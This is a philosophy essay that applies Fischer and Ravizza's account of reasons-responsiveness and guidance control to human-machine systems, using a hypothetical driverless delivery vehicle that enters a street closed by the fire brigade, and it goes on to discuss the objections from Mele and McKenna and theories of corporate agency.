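# Weak reactivity to reasons in human-machine systems

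## Reacting to reasons, in a person and in a system

Many philosophers hold that people are responsible for an action only if they controlled it. Several explain this control as responsiveness to reasons, meaning that whatever led to the action must have been able to take account of considerations for and against it. Responsiveness combines receptivity, the capacity to recognise reasons, with reactivity, the capacity to act on recognised reasons. In *Moral Responsibility for Actions*, a chapter of the 1998 book that sets out their theory, John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza argue that responsibility requires a stronger capacity to recognise reasons than to act on them. They require only weak reactivity, which means that in at least one possible scenario the same process, given a sufficient reason to do otherwise, would have led the person to do otherwise for that reason.

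Fischer and Ravizza meant their theory for individual people. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) applies it to human-machine systems, in which operators, software and procedures together produce an outcome. One part of such a system may recognise a reason while another part acts, and it is not obvious what it would mean for the whole system to react to that reason.

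### The closed street

In a hypothetical delivery service, software steers driverless vehicles that carry groceries across a city. Remote operators can reroute a vehicle, but only after it sends a request for help. Under written rules, it sends one only when the software has found no clear path and the vehicle has stood still for thirty seconds. One evening a block of flats catches fire. The fire brigade closes the street with a row of cones and sends the company a notice, which an operator reads. When a vehicle arrives, its software registers the cones as obstacles but finds a gap wide enough to drive through. The vehicle therefore sends no request, and the operator cannot reroute it. It drives into the closed street and stops across a fire hose.

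The closure was a sufficient reason to turn back, meaning that, all things considered, it was strong enough to justify doing so. An operator in the service knew about the closure but could not steer, and the software that steered had no access to the notice. Whether the service still had the kind of control that responsibility requires depends on what that control is.

### Guidance control and the mechanism

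Fischer and Ravizza call this guidance control. They contrast it with regulative control, the ability to choose among alternative courses of action. Guidance control is attractive partly because people could have it even if determinism is true, meaning that the past and the laws of nature make everything they do inevitable. In that case, regulative control may be an illusion.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compatibilism* (2004) gives an example in which the musician Frank Zappa is playing the banjo of his own free will. Had Jimi Hendrix walked into the studio and asked him to play electric guitar, Zappa would happily have switched. Unknown to Zappa, a benevolent demon called Jerry Garcia wants to hear the banjo and will manipulate him at the first sign that he might stop. Zappa never shows one, so Garcia does nothing. Zappa plays for his own reasons and seems as responsible for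 his playing as anyone could be. Yet he lacks regulative control, because with Garcia there he could not have stopped, whoever asked him to.

Fischer responded by focusing on the mechanism that actually produced the playing, which is a narrower set of features than the whole person. Garcia is not part of that mechanism, so we can imagine it unchanged with Garcia gone and Hendrix present. In that case, Zappa picks up the guitar. This imagined switch is evidence that the mechanism actually at work was sensitive to reasons. It does not show whether Zappa could have brought the other scenario about.

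The same exercise works for the delivery service: we keep the driving software, the operators with their training and the thirty-second rule fixed, change the circumstances, and see what the vehicle does. If a manager cuts the thirty seconds to five, we are probably testing a different mechanism. Even for people, it is unclear when one mechanism becomes another. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *State of the Art*, a supplement to the entry on compatibilism, Fischer and Ravizza rely on examples and intuition and have no principle for telling mechanisms apart. The philosopher Ishtiyaque Haji offers one, which holds fixed the agent's scheme of values and the motivation behind the desire that led to the action. Changes to software and rule books are easier to track because they have version numbers, but correcting a typo should not count as creating a new mechanism.

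One could also try to explain responsibility without mechanisms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a proposal by Carolina Sartorio, who counts the absence of a request from Hendrix among the actual causes of Zappa's playing and so explains Zappa's responsibility by those causes alone. But the mechanism is a convenient place to start for anyone who wants to bring machines into the theory, because it need not be a mind.

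Guidance control also requires that the mechanism be the agent's own. Fischer and Ravizza explain this as having taken responsibility for the mechanism. The agent sees that her conduct makes a difference in the world, accepts that others may fairly praise or blame her for it, and has come to these beliefs in an appropriate way. This requirement is separate from responsiveness, because brainwashing can install a mechanism that responds to reasons but is not the agent's own.

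### Seeing a reason and acting on it

In another example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Matilda is waltzing at a dance and having the time of her life. She would not stop for $100, but she would for $1,000, because she needs the money. Someone then tells her that her mother has had a serious accident and needs her help. Matilda sees that, by her own standards of decent conduct, she ought to go, but she keeps waltzing. She is receptive to the reason but does not react to it, and few people would excuse her for that. On Fischer and Ravizza's account, she still controls what she is doing, because she would have stopped for some other reasons.

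Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an agoraphobe who could rescue someone in the street without serious risk. He agrees that he ought to help but stays indoors. At the moment of decision he looks like Matilda, who also saw the reason to act and didn't act on it. But if no reason would get him through the door in any of the other scenarios, his mechanism lacks reactivity, and he has an excuse that Matilda does not.

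*Reasons-Responsiveness and Moral Responsibility* quotes a definition on which a mechanism is strongly reasons-responsive if, whenever it operated and there was sufficient reason to do otherwise, the agent would recognise that reason and choose accordingly. Matilda fails this test, as does everyone who knowingly does wrong. If responsibility required strong responsiveness, nobody could be blamed for knowingly doing wrong. Weak reasons-responsiveness requires only one possible scenario in which the mechanism operates, there is sufficient reason to do otherwise, and the agent does otherwise for that reason. Fischer and Ravizza began with this version and came to think it too weak. If Matilda would stop for exactly $1,000 but not for $1,001 or any other sum, she would satisfy the weak version, even though something would be badly wrong with how she deals with reasons.

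Their final version is moderate reasons-responsiveness. *Reasons-responsiveness and degrees of responsibility* (Coates and Swenson, 2012) quotes the definition, which combines regular receptivity with weak reactivity. Regular receptivity means that the agent recognises reasons, some of them moral, in a pattern that makes sense to an outsider who knows her values and beliefs. Weak reactivity means that she "would react to at least one sufficient reason to do otherwise" in some possible scenario.

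| Strength | Recognising sufficient reasons | Acting on them |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | In at least one possible scenario | In that same scenario |
| Moderate | In a regular, understandable pattern that includes some moral reasons | In at least one possible scenario |
| Strong | Whenever the mechanism operates and there is such a reason | Whenever the mechanism operates and there is such a reason |

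The asymmetry in the middle row is easy to miss because the story of the Matilda who stops for exactly $1,000 is about what she would do, whereas the definition requires a pattern in what she recognizes as a reason. Coates and Swenson give a clearer example of a failure of recognition. Eric, deciding whether to buy a Super Bowl ticket, counts a price of $1,000 as a reason not to, but sees no such reason in a price of $1,001, $2,000 or $5,000, so he has not grasped what is wrong with paying $1,000. Taken literally, a Matilda who saw the force of every larger sum but would still stop only for $1,000 would satisfy the definition. Fischer and Ravizza require so little reaction because they take one reaction to show a general capacity to react, a claim that their critics have attacked.

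Marcia, another of Coates and Swenson's characters, shows that weak reactivity is an easy standard to meet. She has promised to fetch a friend from the airport, but she is depressed and stays at home, though she sees that she ought to go. She is weakly reactive because, even with her depressed reasoning unchanged, a credible caller offering $1,000,000 would plausibly get her out of the apartment, as would the smell of smoke. Coates and Swenson conclude that she is responsible to some degree for breaking her promise, but less so than a friend who broke the same promise to watch a film.

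The delivery service fails the strong standard, because there was sufficient reason to turn back in the closed street and the vehicle did not. The moderate standard requires regular receptivity and weak reactivity. If the operators reliably understand closure notices from the police and the water company as well as the fire brigade, the service seems regularly receptive, provided that an operator's recognition can count as the service's. One other scenario is enough to show weak reactivity. If the fire brigade had put a solid barrier across the whole street instead of a row of cones, the software would have found no gap, the vehicle would have stood for thirty seconds and signalled for help, and the operator who had read the notice would have sent it round by another road. The software, the operators and the rules would all have been the same as in the actual case. By this test, the service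 is in Matilda's position, not the agoraphobe's.

### From reasons-responsiveness to tracking

All this assumes that the test applies to the service. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven arrived at that idea through meaningful human control, a phrase from the debate over autonomous weapons. It means control that keeps humans responsible for what an autonomous system does, even when nobody steers it directly. Scholars and policy-makers widely supported the principle but lacked a detailed theory of what it meant. Guidance control could supply one, provided that the mechanism behind an action can include things outside a single person's head. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven point to philosophers of mind who hold that thinking extends into tools and surroundings, and they propose that autonomous systems can likewise be part of the mechanisms through which people act. This leaves open whose action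 the result is.

The components of guidance control, ownership and responsiveness, become tracing and tracking. Tracing requires that at least one human who designs or uses the system be in a position to understand both what it can do and that others may hold her to account for its effects. Tracking requires that the system respond to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances, however many layers of software separate a person from the effect. The definition does not specify which humans' reasons these are.

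The word "tracking" comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. (Fischer, in *Responsiveness and Moral Responsibility*, had already drawn an analogy between his own model and Nozick's work.) Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven explain the theory with a tennis match. Someone watching a Wimbledon final between Federer and Nadal fetches a coffee, comes back, sees Federer serving for the match against Nadal and switches off, sure that Federer is champion. In fact rain had stopped play, and the BBC was showing the previous year's final, in which Federer also beat Nadal. The real match resumes later and Federer wins it. The viewer's belief is true and well supported, but it is not knowledge, because he would have believed the same thing had Federer lost. Nozick's remedy was to add two subjunctive conditionals, statements about what would happen if something were the case:

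- If the proposition were false, the person would not believe it.
- If the proposition were true, the person would believe it.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply both conditionals to a method of finding out. A military system for detecting children at a target must register children if they are there and must not if they aren't. For the delivery service, the corresponding conditionals are that if the street were closed, the service as it now works would register the closure, and if the street were open, it would not. They also want the system's behaviour to follow the moral reasons of the people concerned. If there were sufficient reason to stay out of the street, the vehicle would stay out, and if there were none, it would drive on. Both conditionals are needed because a vehicle that turned back at every junction would never enter a closed street, but its turning back would have nothing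 to do with closures.

A system can also give good results by tracking the wrong thing. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite an image classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies with great success. Most of the wolves in its training pictures stood in snow, and the classifier had learned to detect the snow. It would have classified a husky in snow as a wolf. Similarly, the driving software in the closed street responds to the width of the gap ahead, which is often related to whether a street is closed but wasn't that evening.

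These conditionals require more than weak reactivity does. Saying that the vehicle would stay out, given sufficient reason, describes what ordinarily happens in such cases, whereas weak reactivity requires only a single possible case, however remote. In form, the conditionals are closer to strong reasons-responsiveness, the standard that every knowing wrongdoer fails. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven avoid such a strict standard by requiring a system to track the relevant reasons "in a sufficient number of occasions". What is sufficient varies with the setting, so a robot in healthcare should be more responsive to a user's distress than one in a shop. They set a high threshold for automated driving, expecting the system to be able to comply at all times with all the traffic rules a public authority lays down. Those rules surely include a closure by the fire brigade. The delivery service therefore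 very probably fails the tracking condition, even though it has the one possible reaction required for weak reactivity.

Their summary of Fischer and Ravizza already contains this difference. It says that a person with guidance control can recognise strong reasons and bring himself to act on them "in a sufficiently broad range of circumstances". This range applies to both capacities, whereas in the 1998 definition it applies only to recognition. The low requirement for reaction was lost in the move from persons to systems. That matters little to designers, since nobody would approve a vehicle just for being able to keep out of a closed street once. But a standard for good design may well be higher than the minimum for responsibility, which weak reactivity was meant to capture.

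### Weak reactivity restated for a system

Later papers from Delft University of Technology, where the 2018 account originated, also define tracking as a single requirement. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, apply it to a whole system of humans and AI. They compare it to a thermometer, in which the mercury rises and falls with the temperature but doesn't move when only the humidity changes. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, explains Fischer and Ravizza's receptivity and reactivity as capacities of an agent. For a system, Kozlovski describes tracking as identifying the relevant reasons, weighing them, and acting on their overall merits. Those steps could be sorted into receptivity and reactivity, but Kozlovski presents them together as what an automated vehicle must be able to do to satisfy the tracking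 condition.

A separate statement of weak reactivity for a system is therefore a reconstruction. It joins the reactive half of Fischer and Ravizza's definition to the wider mechanism of Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, and neither pair of authors puts it this way. It also covers reaction alone. Guidance control requires regular receptivity and ownership besides, so a system could meet the condition without anyone being responsible for what it did. A human-machine system that has acted in a certain way is weakly reactive if there is at least one possible scenario in which:

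1. the same mechanism operates, that is, the operators, software and procedures that actually led to the action (for the delivery service, the same driving software, the same operators and the same rule on asking for help);
2. there is a sufficient reason to act otherwise, such as the fire brigade's closure of the street;
3. some part of the system recognises that reason, whether an operator who reads the notice or software that identifies a closure sign;
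4. the system as a whole acts differently, so that the vehicle stays out of the street (an operator's alarm at the screen is not enough);
5. the system acts differently for that reason: a vehicle that turns away only because a fallen tree blocks the road has not reacted to the closure.

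## Why one possible reaction was thought to be enough

Fischer and Ravizza require only one possible reaction because they believe that reactivity is "all of a piece": whatever can act on one reason to do otherwise can act on the others too. If this is wrong, the condition for human-machine systems loses its justification, because a single reaction may then be no evidence that the system could have acted on the reason that mattered.

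### The argument

A man tells his employer that he can't get up at six, but on the day of his holiday flight he gets up at four. The employer will conclude that he could have got up for work too, and most people would agree, because getting out of bed takes the same abilities whatever the reason.

Fischer and Ravizza reason about mechanisms in much the same way. Todd and Tognazzini (2008), in *A Problem for Guidance Control*, quote their central claim from the 1998 book, which is that a mechanism able to react to some reason to do otherwise is able to react to every such reason. With its premises written out, the argument goes roughly like this:

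1. In at least one possible scenario, the mechanism that actually led to the action recognises a sufficient reason to do otherwise and does otherwise for that reason.
2. A mechanism that does this has the capacity to turn a recognised reason into a choice and then into behaviour.
3. This capacity is general: a mechanism that can act on one recognised reason to do otherwise can act on any other.
4. So the mechanism could have acted on the reason that was actually present, provided that it recognised it.
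5. As far as reactivity goes, responsibility requires only that the mechanism have this capacity, whether or not it used it.
6. So one possible reaction is enough.

As in Zappa's case, the capacity belongs to the mechanism. In the 1998 book, Fischer and Ravizza say that this general capacity helps to ground responsibility, not the agent's power to do otherwise. Since Matilda would have stopped waltzing for $1,000, her mechanism had the capacity to make her stop for her mother.

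The first premise is slightly stronger than it seems. In *What Time Travel Teaches Us About Moral Responsibility*, Cyr and Tognazzini restate weak reactivity so that the one reaction must occur in one of the scenarios that make up the agent's regular receptivity. A freak reaction by someone who otherwise did not understand reasons would not count.

The argument depends mostly on premise 3. Premise 2 is close to a truism, and premise 5 is what people ordinarily assume when they blame someone for not doing what he could have done. Premise 3 is a substantial claim about how agents work. It implies that no step between recognising a reason and acting on it depends on which reason it is. According to Todd and Tognazzini, many commentators have criticised it, including the philosophers Derk Pereboom and Gary Watson.

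### Why recognition needs a pattern and action does not

Fischer and Ravizza could have avoided premise 3 by requiring a regular pattern of reactions as well as a regular pattern of recognition. But this would excuse a landlord who sees as clearly as anyone why he should return his tenants' deposits, yet returns them only when a tenant threatens to sue. He would not be moved by a tenant's hardship or by his own promise. He would escape responsibility because he ignores so many reasons, while a better landlord who kept one deposit in a weak moment would be responsible for keeping it. Weak reactivity avoids this result, since the bad landlord's response to the threat of a lawsuit is enough to show that he can act on a reason.

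The case is different when someone can't recognise the reason. Todd and Tognazzini imagine a man, Tony, who slaps someone to amuse a friend. Tony recognises that the pain of a slap is a reason not to slap Jessica, Brian or anyone else, but inexplicably he cannot recognise this for his actual victim. His mechanism seems to pass the test of moderate reasons-responsiveness, because the pattern of reasons he recognises can be regular despite a gap, and he would refrain from slapping Jessica because it would hurt her. Yet it seems unfair to blame him for ignoring a reason he could not have recognised.

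To deal with Tony, Todd and Tognazzini propose also requiring a possible scenario in which the same mechanism operates, the same reason is present, and the agent recognises it. They add no such requirement for reactivity, where Fischer and Ravizza's account rules out local failures. If premise 3 is true, there could not be a second Tony who recognises that his victim's pain is a reason not to slap him, and who can hold back to spare anyone else pain, but who cannot hold back for this victim.

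### The man who would leave only for a fire

Alfred Mele's objection, published in 2000, concerns Fred, whose agoraphobia is so severe that he has not left his house in ten years, whatever his family has said or offered. He misses his daughter's wedding because of it. But he is even more afraid of fire, and if the house had been on fire on the day of the wedding, he would have left and attended. In that scenario he has a sufficient reason to leave, recognises it and acts on it, so he is weakly reactive. Mele doubts that Fred is responsible for staying at home, assuming that he isn't responsible for having the phobia. He also points out that even for an extreme phobia or addiction, we can usually imagine some reason that would have moved the person.

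Fischer and Ravizza (2000), in *Replies*, accept that Fred is responsible and try to make this result less strange. One could reply instead that a man running from a fire no longer acts from the same mechanism, but they do not. They say that someone with an irresistible urge lacks control, as does someone whose behaviour another person brings about by manipulating his brain. Fred's urges are strong but not irresistible, and calling him responsible distinguishes him from both.

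They also separate responsibility from blame. On the view they adopt, being responsible for something means being a fitting target for attitudes such as resentment or respect. It is a separate question whether anyone should resent Fred, all things considered, and they would not be inclined to blame him as Mele describes him. They suggest that the drastic incentive he needed could help a theory of blame explain why. Coates and Swenson later took a similar approach to reactivity in their account of degrees of responsibility.

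This makes the verdict on Fred easier to accept, but it gives little support to premise 3. The imagined fire shows that Fred's fear of the street can give way to a greater fear, but not that it could have given way to love for his daughter. In a footnote, Fischer and Ravizza say that Fred's mechanism can respond even to the reason he actually had. They base this on the claim that reactivity is all of a piece, which Fred's case puts in doubt.

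Six years later, in *The Free Will Revolution (Continued)*, Fischer (2006) replied to Mele a second time and said he could accept a stronger reactivity condition, one that people with maladies as severe as Fred's would fail. He pictured "spheres of responsiveness", in which a reaction in an outer sphere, such as Fred's flight from a fire, would not necessarily show enough responsiveness for responsibility. He didn't say where the borders lie and admitted that he was unsure about such cases. He thought a largely successful theory may still give uncomfortable results in borderline cases.

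The change would keep premise 3 and give up premise 5. Fischer notes that the spheres are consistent with reactivity's being all of a piece, because an agent who can react to any reason may still find it very difficult in a particular context. On this view, Fred could have gone to the wedding, but doing so would have been so difficult that having the capacity no longer makes him responsible. Todd and Tognazzini read the same paper as arguing that the basic theory would survive without the "all of a piece" claim. On either reading, one possible reaction is no longer enough, because it has to be a reaction of the right sort, and somebody has to specify which sort that is.

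Waller (2014), in *Revising Reasons Reactivity*, also starts from Mele's agoraphobic and refines weak reactivity by distinguishing weakly sufficient from strongly sufficient reasons. Fred's case shows why the strength of a reason might matter. The original definition counts both the wedding and the fire as sufficient reasons to go out, without considering how much more pressing the fire is. If a reaction counted only when the reason was about as strong as the one the agent ignored, Fred's flight from a burning house would have no bearing on whether he was responsible for missing the wedding.

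### The reason that Matilda ignored

Matilda's case is enough to support Michael McKenna's objection, even though it involves no phobia or extreme incentive. She kept waltzing after hearing of her mother's accident, and people blame her for ignoring it. But the evidence that she could react to reasons is that she would have stopped for $1,000, which is not the reason they blame her for ignoring.

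The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that if determinism is true, Matilda does not stop in the nearest possible scenario in which she has the same reason to stop. Fischer and Ravizza therefore have to confirm her reactivity by looking at other reasons. The encyclopedia calls this ironic and leaves open whether it is a ground for rejecting their view. Premise 3 makes the irony tolerable because, if reactivity is all of a piece, what Matilda would do for money shows what her mechanism could do for her mother. Without that premise, her interest in money would be irrelevant.

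McKenna first raised this challenge in 2000 and offered a solution in 2005, in *Reasons Reactivity and Incompatibilist Intuitions*. His solution, which closely resembles a suggestion he finds in Ishtiyaque Haji's work, is to keep the reason the same and change the agent's background beliefs. Matilda might hear the same news about her mother while believing that there will be another dance next week. If she would then leave, she would be reacting to her mother's accident, regardless of what she would do for money.

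It isn't always clear whether a change of belief leaves the reason the same. Suppose Matilda would go only if she believed nobody else could reach the hospital. We could say she has the same reason in new circumstances, or that she has a new and stronger reason. The belief about next week's dance is a clearer test, because it makes staying less attractive without adding to the case for going.

McKenna also mentions a different remedy, which is to strengthen the reactivity requirement enough to meet such objections but keep it weaker than receptivity. He credits Mele with observing that it would be hard to say how much weaker. Holding the reason fixed avoids this question. It also does not need premise 3, since the reaction it requires is to the reason that the agent actually ignored.

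### A cancellation and a closed street

We can mostly only guess at what happens in a person between recognising a reason and acting on it, but in the delivery service much of that process is in the software and the written rules, so we can check whether premise 3 is true.

Suppose a customer cancels her order while the vehicle is on its way. The cancellation goes straight to the route planner, the part of the driving software that chooses where the vehicle goes, and the vehicle turns back. Now suppose nobody cancels, but an operator watching the vehicle's camera sees the cones and the fire engines and understands that the street is closed. The rules let her stop a vehicle only when the software sends a request. The software has found a gap and sends no request, so she watches the vehicle drive in.

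The cancellation meets every clause of the condition for a weakly reactive system. The software, the operators and the rules are the same as in the closed street. Nobody wants the groceries any more, which is a sufficient reason to turn back, at least by the company's own standards. The route planner registers the cancellation, and the vehicle turns back because of it. By premise 3, the service could therefore also have acted on the closure that the operator saw. But although the service recognises the closure too, nothing she saw could have changed the vehicle's course as long as the software sent no request.

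The revisions made for Fred don't help with the delivery service. Fred reacts only to an extreme incentive, so Fischer's spheres would exclude his reaction as too remote, and a condition that considered the strength of reasons could exclude it too. The delivery service reacts to a trivial reason, an unwanted bag of groceries, but not to a grave one. A cancellation is an everyday event that belongs in the innermost sphere, so the spheres would not exclude the service's reaction to it.

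Requiring more reactions would not help either, because a thousand cancellations show no more about closures than one does. McKenna notes a similar point in Fischer and Ravizza's book. If a woman would help an injured man only when he wore a Yankees cap, it would be no improvement if she would also help him when he had just been singing a Beatles song or smelled of garlic.

A defender of premise 3 could say that the service never recognised the closure, because the operator's recognition doesn't count as the service's until it reaches the part that steers. A mechanism cannot be expected to act on a reason that it hasn't recognised, so this would save the premise, but only by definition. If recognising a reason means getting it to the steering, every blocked reason becomes an unrecognised one, and premise 3 no longer rules anything out. The fault would also reappear as a failure of receptivity.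 Like Tony, the service would be able to recognise most reasons but not all, since it would miss closures that only an operator has seen, and its case would need Todd and Tognazzini's extra requirement.

Another defence would treat the handling of cancellations as a separate mechanism, so that the vehicle's turning back for the customer is no evidence about the mechanism that drove it into the closed street. However one divides a system into mechanisms, this defence undermines the idea that we can learn about all reasons from a reaction to one. If each route from a reason to the vehicle's movement is its own mechanism, a reaction shows only what one route can do, and it takes a separate reaction to show anything about closures.

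The fault is not in the operator, who would have stopped the vehicle from a desk with a working stop button. Cyr and Tognazzini discuss a principle, proposed by the philosopher Yishai Cohen, that a mechanism's responsiveness depends only on the agent's intrinsic properties. They grant that it sounds true, since a person's capacity to decide does not seem to depend on what is happening across town. But in the delivery service, the operator's ability to act on what she sees depends on a rule and on software in a vehicle several streets away. Both are external to her but part of the service. So even if reactivity is all of a piece in each operator, it need not be in a system that contains them.

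### What would restore the inference

Suppose the company rebuilds the service around a single list of instructions to stop or turn back. Customers, operators and the driving software can all add to the list, and the route planner must take account of every entry. If the vehicle responded to one cancelled order, that would now be good evidence that it could also have stayed out of the closed street, because both reasons would affect its driving through the same list and planner.

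Even then the cancellation tests only the part of the path that the two reasons share. It shows that an entry on the list can turn the vehicle round. It doesn't show that the operator's console can add an entry, and someone would have to establish this separately, by reading the design or by trying the console. So a version of premise 3 that is true of the rebuilt service would have to mention the list:

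- Every part of the system that can recognise a reason to do otherwise can pass it to one shared point.
- Whatever reaches that point can change the action, whichever part it came from.

Given these two facts, one reaction is enough to show that the path from the shared point to the action works. The argument depends mostly on the two facts, which no single reaction could prove.

The shared path needn't give every reason the same weight. If the route planner let a delivery deadline outweigh the closure, the vehicle would still drive in. The service would then have used a capacity it had, but badly, which is Matilda's failing. Under the actual rules, however, the route planner never weighs what the operator has seen.

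A company that kept its two channels could still make the narrower claim that a reaction to one reason shows a capacity to react to others that arrive through the same channel. Todd and Tognazzini consider a similar idea about receptivity. They suggest that it may be "part of a piece", so that someone who can recognise one reason of a given type can recognise every reason of that type. A friend who sees why he should keep a promise to Jim can hardly plead that he can't see why he should keep one to Jill. They find the idea appealing, but it doesn't solve their problem, because a person might be blind to a whole type of reason. The company's claim has the same limit, since a reaction to one cancellation would show that the delivery service can react to cancellations in general, but not that it can react to the operator's closure.

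The alternative is to test the service with the reason it actually failed to act on, as McKenna does with people. The service passes this test in the earlier scenario, where a solid barrier blocks the whole street and the vehicle has to ask for help. The operator knows that the fire brigade has closed the street, so she sends the vehicle round by another road. The service is reacting to the closure itself, because an operator who thought a careless builder had left the barrier there might have found the vehicle a way past it.

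But the operator's knowledge can have an effect only because the barrier has already stopped the vehicle. Compare a Matilda who could leave for her mother's sake only once the band had packed up. We would hesitate to say that she could have left while the music was playing, and her leaving afterwards would not settle whether she could. Similarly, whether the service could have reacted to the closure when there was a gap depends on scenarios with a gap, and in those the operator's knowledge changes nothing unless something else stops the vehicle. McKenna's method works for Matilda when the altered belief leaves her free to act on the news or not. Here, the operator's knowledge could not have had an effect without the altered circumstance.

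### Divided people

People may also have separate channels for different reasons. Mele's description suggests that fear of fire can get Fred out of the house but love for his daughter cannot. An addict might put the drug away at once if a police officer walked in, yet be unable to do it for his children. If such people work this way, the delivery service differs from them only in that its division is written down.

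| Case | Would react to | Did not react to | What stood in the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matilda | An offer of $1,000 | Her mother's accident | Her pleasure in the dance |
| Fred | A fire in the house | His daughter's wedding | Agoraphobia |
| Delivery service | A customer's cancellation | A closure seen by an operator | The rule that she may stop a vehicle only on request |

This reply counters the idea that machines are a special problem, but it doesn't establish premise 3. If people are divided in the way the service is, the premise is false of them too, and one reaction was never enough to show that they could have acted on the reason they ignored. If people are not divided, the premise may be true of them, but we can't apply it to the service without checking how the service is put together.

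Fischer and Ravizza would probably deny that Fred is divided. They would say that he could have gone to the wedding, but that it would have been terribly hard. This is difficult to disprove for a person, because the line between what someone cannot do and what he finds nearly impossible is obscure. Fischer (2010), in a later *Replies*, explains the experience of an irresistible reason by the intensity of the accompanying urge, and intensity comes in degrees. The rule about requests, however, has no intensity for the operator to overcome, so the vehicle would drive on however determined she was.

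She is more like a sailor in Fischer and Ravizza's reply to Mele. The sailor knows his rudder has broken, through no fault of his own, so he is passive with respect to his boat's direction, and they do not hold him responsible for where it goes. On their account, Fred still has a working rudder but is fighting a very strong current. The service as a whole is harder to classify than either man because its rudder works when a customer pulls on it.

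In their discussion of phobias, Fischer and Ravizza assume that Fred did nothing to bring on his condition. If a person is responsible for having a phobia or addiction, they would look back to how he came to have it, and he might be responsible for what he does now because of what he did then. Nobody chose Fred's agoraphobia, as far as Mele's story goes, but somebody at the delivery company decided that an operator may stop a vehicle only on request. That person could have asked at the time what would happen when an operator saw something that the software had missed.

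## Whose action counts as the system's

Suppose an operator breaks the rule about requests. She has read the fire brigade's notice, sees the vehicle heading for the gap in the cones, and halts it with a command that the company reserves for depot technicians. There was a sufficient reason to stay out of the street, she recognised it, and the vehicle stayed out because of it. But if the service had run as the company intended, the vehicle would have driven in. It is therefore unclear whether the service reacted to the closure or only a disobedient employee did.

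To decide, we need to know which events are the service's own actions. Four views on this disagree even about simple variants of the closed-street case. In each variant, the fire brigade has closed the street and sent its notice.

- In the permitted stop, the cones stand so close together that the software finds no gap. The vehicle waits for thirty seconds and asks for help, and the operator sends it round by another road.
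- In the forbidden stop, there is a gap, so the vehicle sends no request. The operator halts it anyway with the depot command.
- In the police block, an officer sees the vehicle heading for the gap and parks her car in it.
- In the override, a closure sign stands among the cones. The software recognises the sign and brakes, and the vehicle asks for help. The operator has not connected the notice with this street and takes the sign for a leftover from roadworks. She tells the vehicle to go on, and it drives onto the hose.

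### The effect on the street

On the simplest view, the service's action is its final effect on the world. A fire crew needs its hose clear however the vehicle's owner divides up the work, and this view prevents a company from using that division to avoid responsibility. In the override, the software braked when it should have and the operator answered a request, as her job required, but the vehicle still ended up on the hose. On the effect view, the service drove into a closed street, and the braking was only a step on the way there.

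The police block is a harder case. The vehicle stays out of the street, so the service has the right effect, but only because an outsider made any other effect impossible. Something similar happened in 2026 to a vehicle from Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the vehicle tried to overtake police who were creating a rolling roadblock on a freeway, and drove briefly onto the shoulder before they blocked that lane. If it then stayed behind them, the police deserve the credit for keeping it there.

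An officer can also stop a vehicle by holding up her hand. If the software recognises the signal and brakes, the service has acted on a reason she gave it. If she parks in the gap instead, she blocks the vehicle without giving the service a reason. In the delivery service this difference lasts only thirty seconds, because the blocked vehicle then sends a request for help and an operator who has read the notice can reroute it.

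One fix is to count an effect as the system's only if parts of the service caused it. This excludes what the officer did, but it doesn't settle whether the forbidden stop counts. The operator is part of the service, yet the company never authorized her to use the depot command.

### The company's own rules

The philosopher Peter French, who argued in 1979 that corporations can be moral persons, used the term "corporate internal decision structure" for the rules by which an organisation turns individuals' actions into its own decisions. The structure includes a chart of who holds which position and who answers to whom, as well as recognition rules. These determine when a decision counts as the corporation's, partly by the procedure that produced it and partly by its fit with the corporation's basic policy. If a board votes to open a mine, following the proper procedure and in line with policy,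 the corporation has decided to open it, even if every director voted for private reasons.

On this procedure view, the permitted stop is the service's action and the police block is not. The forbidden stop seems to be the operator's own action. But the company's basic policy may well be that its vehicles never obstruct the emergency services. In that case, she broke a procedure to carry out the policy, and the recognition rules conflict. The company could have settled this in advance with a rule that any employee may halt a vehicle to prevent serious harm, which would have made the forbidden stop a permitted one.

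French's view explains why an organisation does not do everything that its employees do with its property. If the operator used the depot command to strand a vehicle across her former husband's drive, nobody would say that the delivery service had a quarrel with him. The view works less well for the override. Suppose the rules forbid operators to send a vehicle past a closure sign. The view would then count the braking as the service's action but the driving in as the operator's, so the service would have reacted to the closure even though its vehicle ended up on the hose. A company could then attribute almost any failure to an employee by making its rules strict enough that somebody had broken one.

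The rule book alone is also not always enough to tell whether an override is authorised. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss the collision avoidance systems that make aircraft swerve out of each other's way. Pilots defer to the system by default in a split-second emergency, but they can override it, and there are policies about when they should. Under these policies, one reason to override is that the other aircraft's pilot has obviously overridden his own system. Whether the first pilot's override is the airline's action or his own lapse would then depend on what the other pilot has done.

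### An agent made of people

In *Group Agency* (2011), Christian List and Philip Pettit say that an organisation needs more than rules to be an agent. It must have some picture of how things are, have goals, and be able to act on the two together. A group can meet these conditions if its members organise themselves so that its judgements stay consistent. Its judgements may then differ from those of its members.

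Imagine three managers of the delivery company are deciding whether to give operators a stop button. They agree the company should install one if operators often see closures the software misses and if a sudden stop is safe for the traffic behind.

| Manager | Do operators see closures the software misses? | Is a sudden stop safe? | Install the button? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head of operations | Yes | Yes | Yes |
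| Head of engineering | Yes | No | No |
| Head of finance | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Two of the three managers accept each condition for installing the button, but only one accepts both. If the company bases its decision on the majority vote on each condition, it will install a button that most of its managers oppose. The judgement in favour of the button is then the company's and cannot be reduced to the view of a majority of its managers.

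List and Pettit hold a group responsible only if it faces a morally significant choice, can judge the options, and controls which one it takes. They argue that a group can have this control even though some individual always performs the act and seems to have all the control. A group controls what its members do in its name if it is organised so that somebody would do it, whoever that turns out to be. They compare this to a flask of boiling water that cracks. A particular molecule breaks the glass, but the boiling explains the crack, because another molecule would have broken the glass if that one had not.

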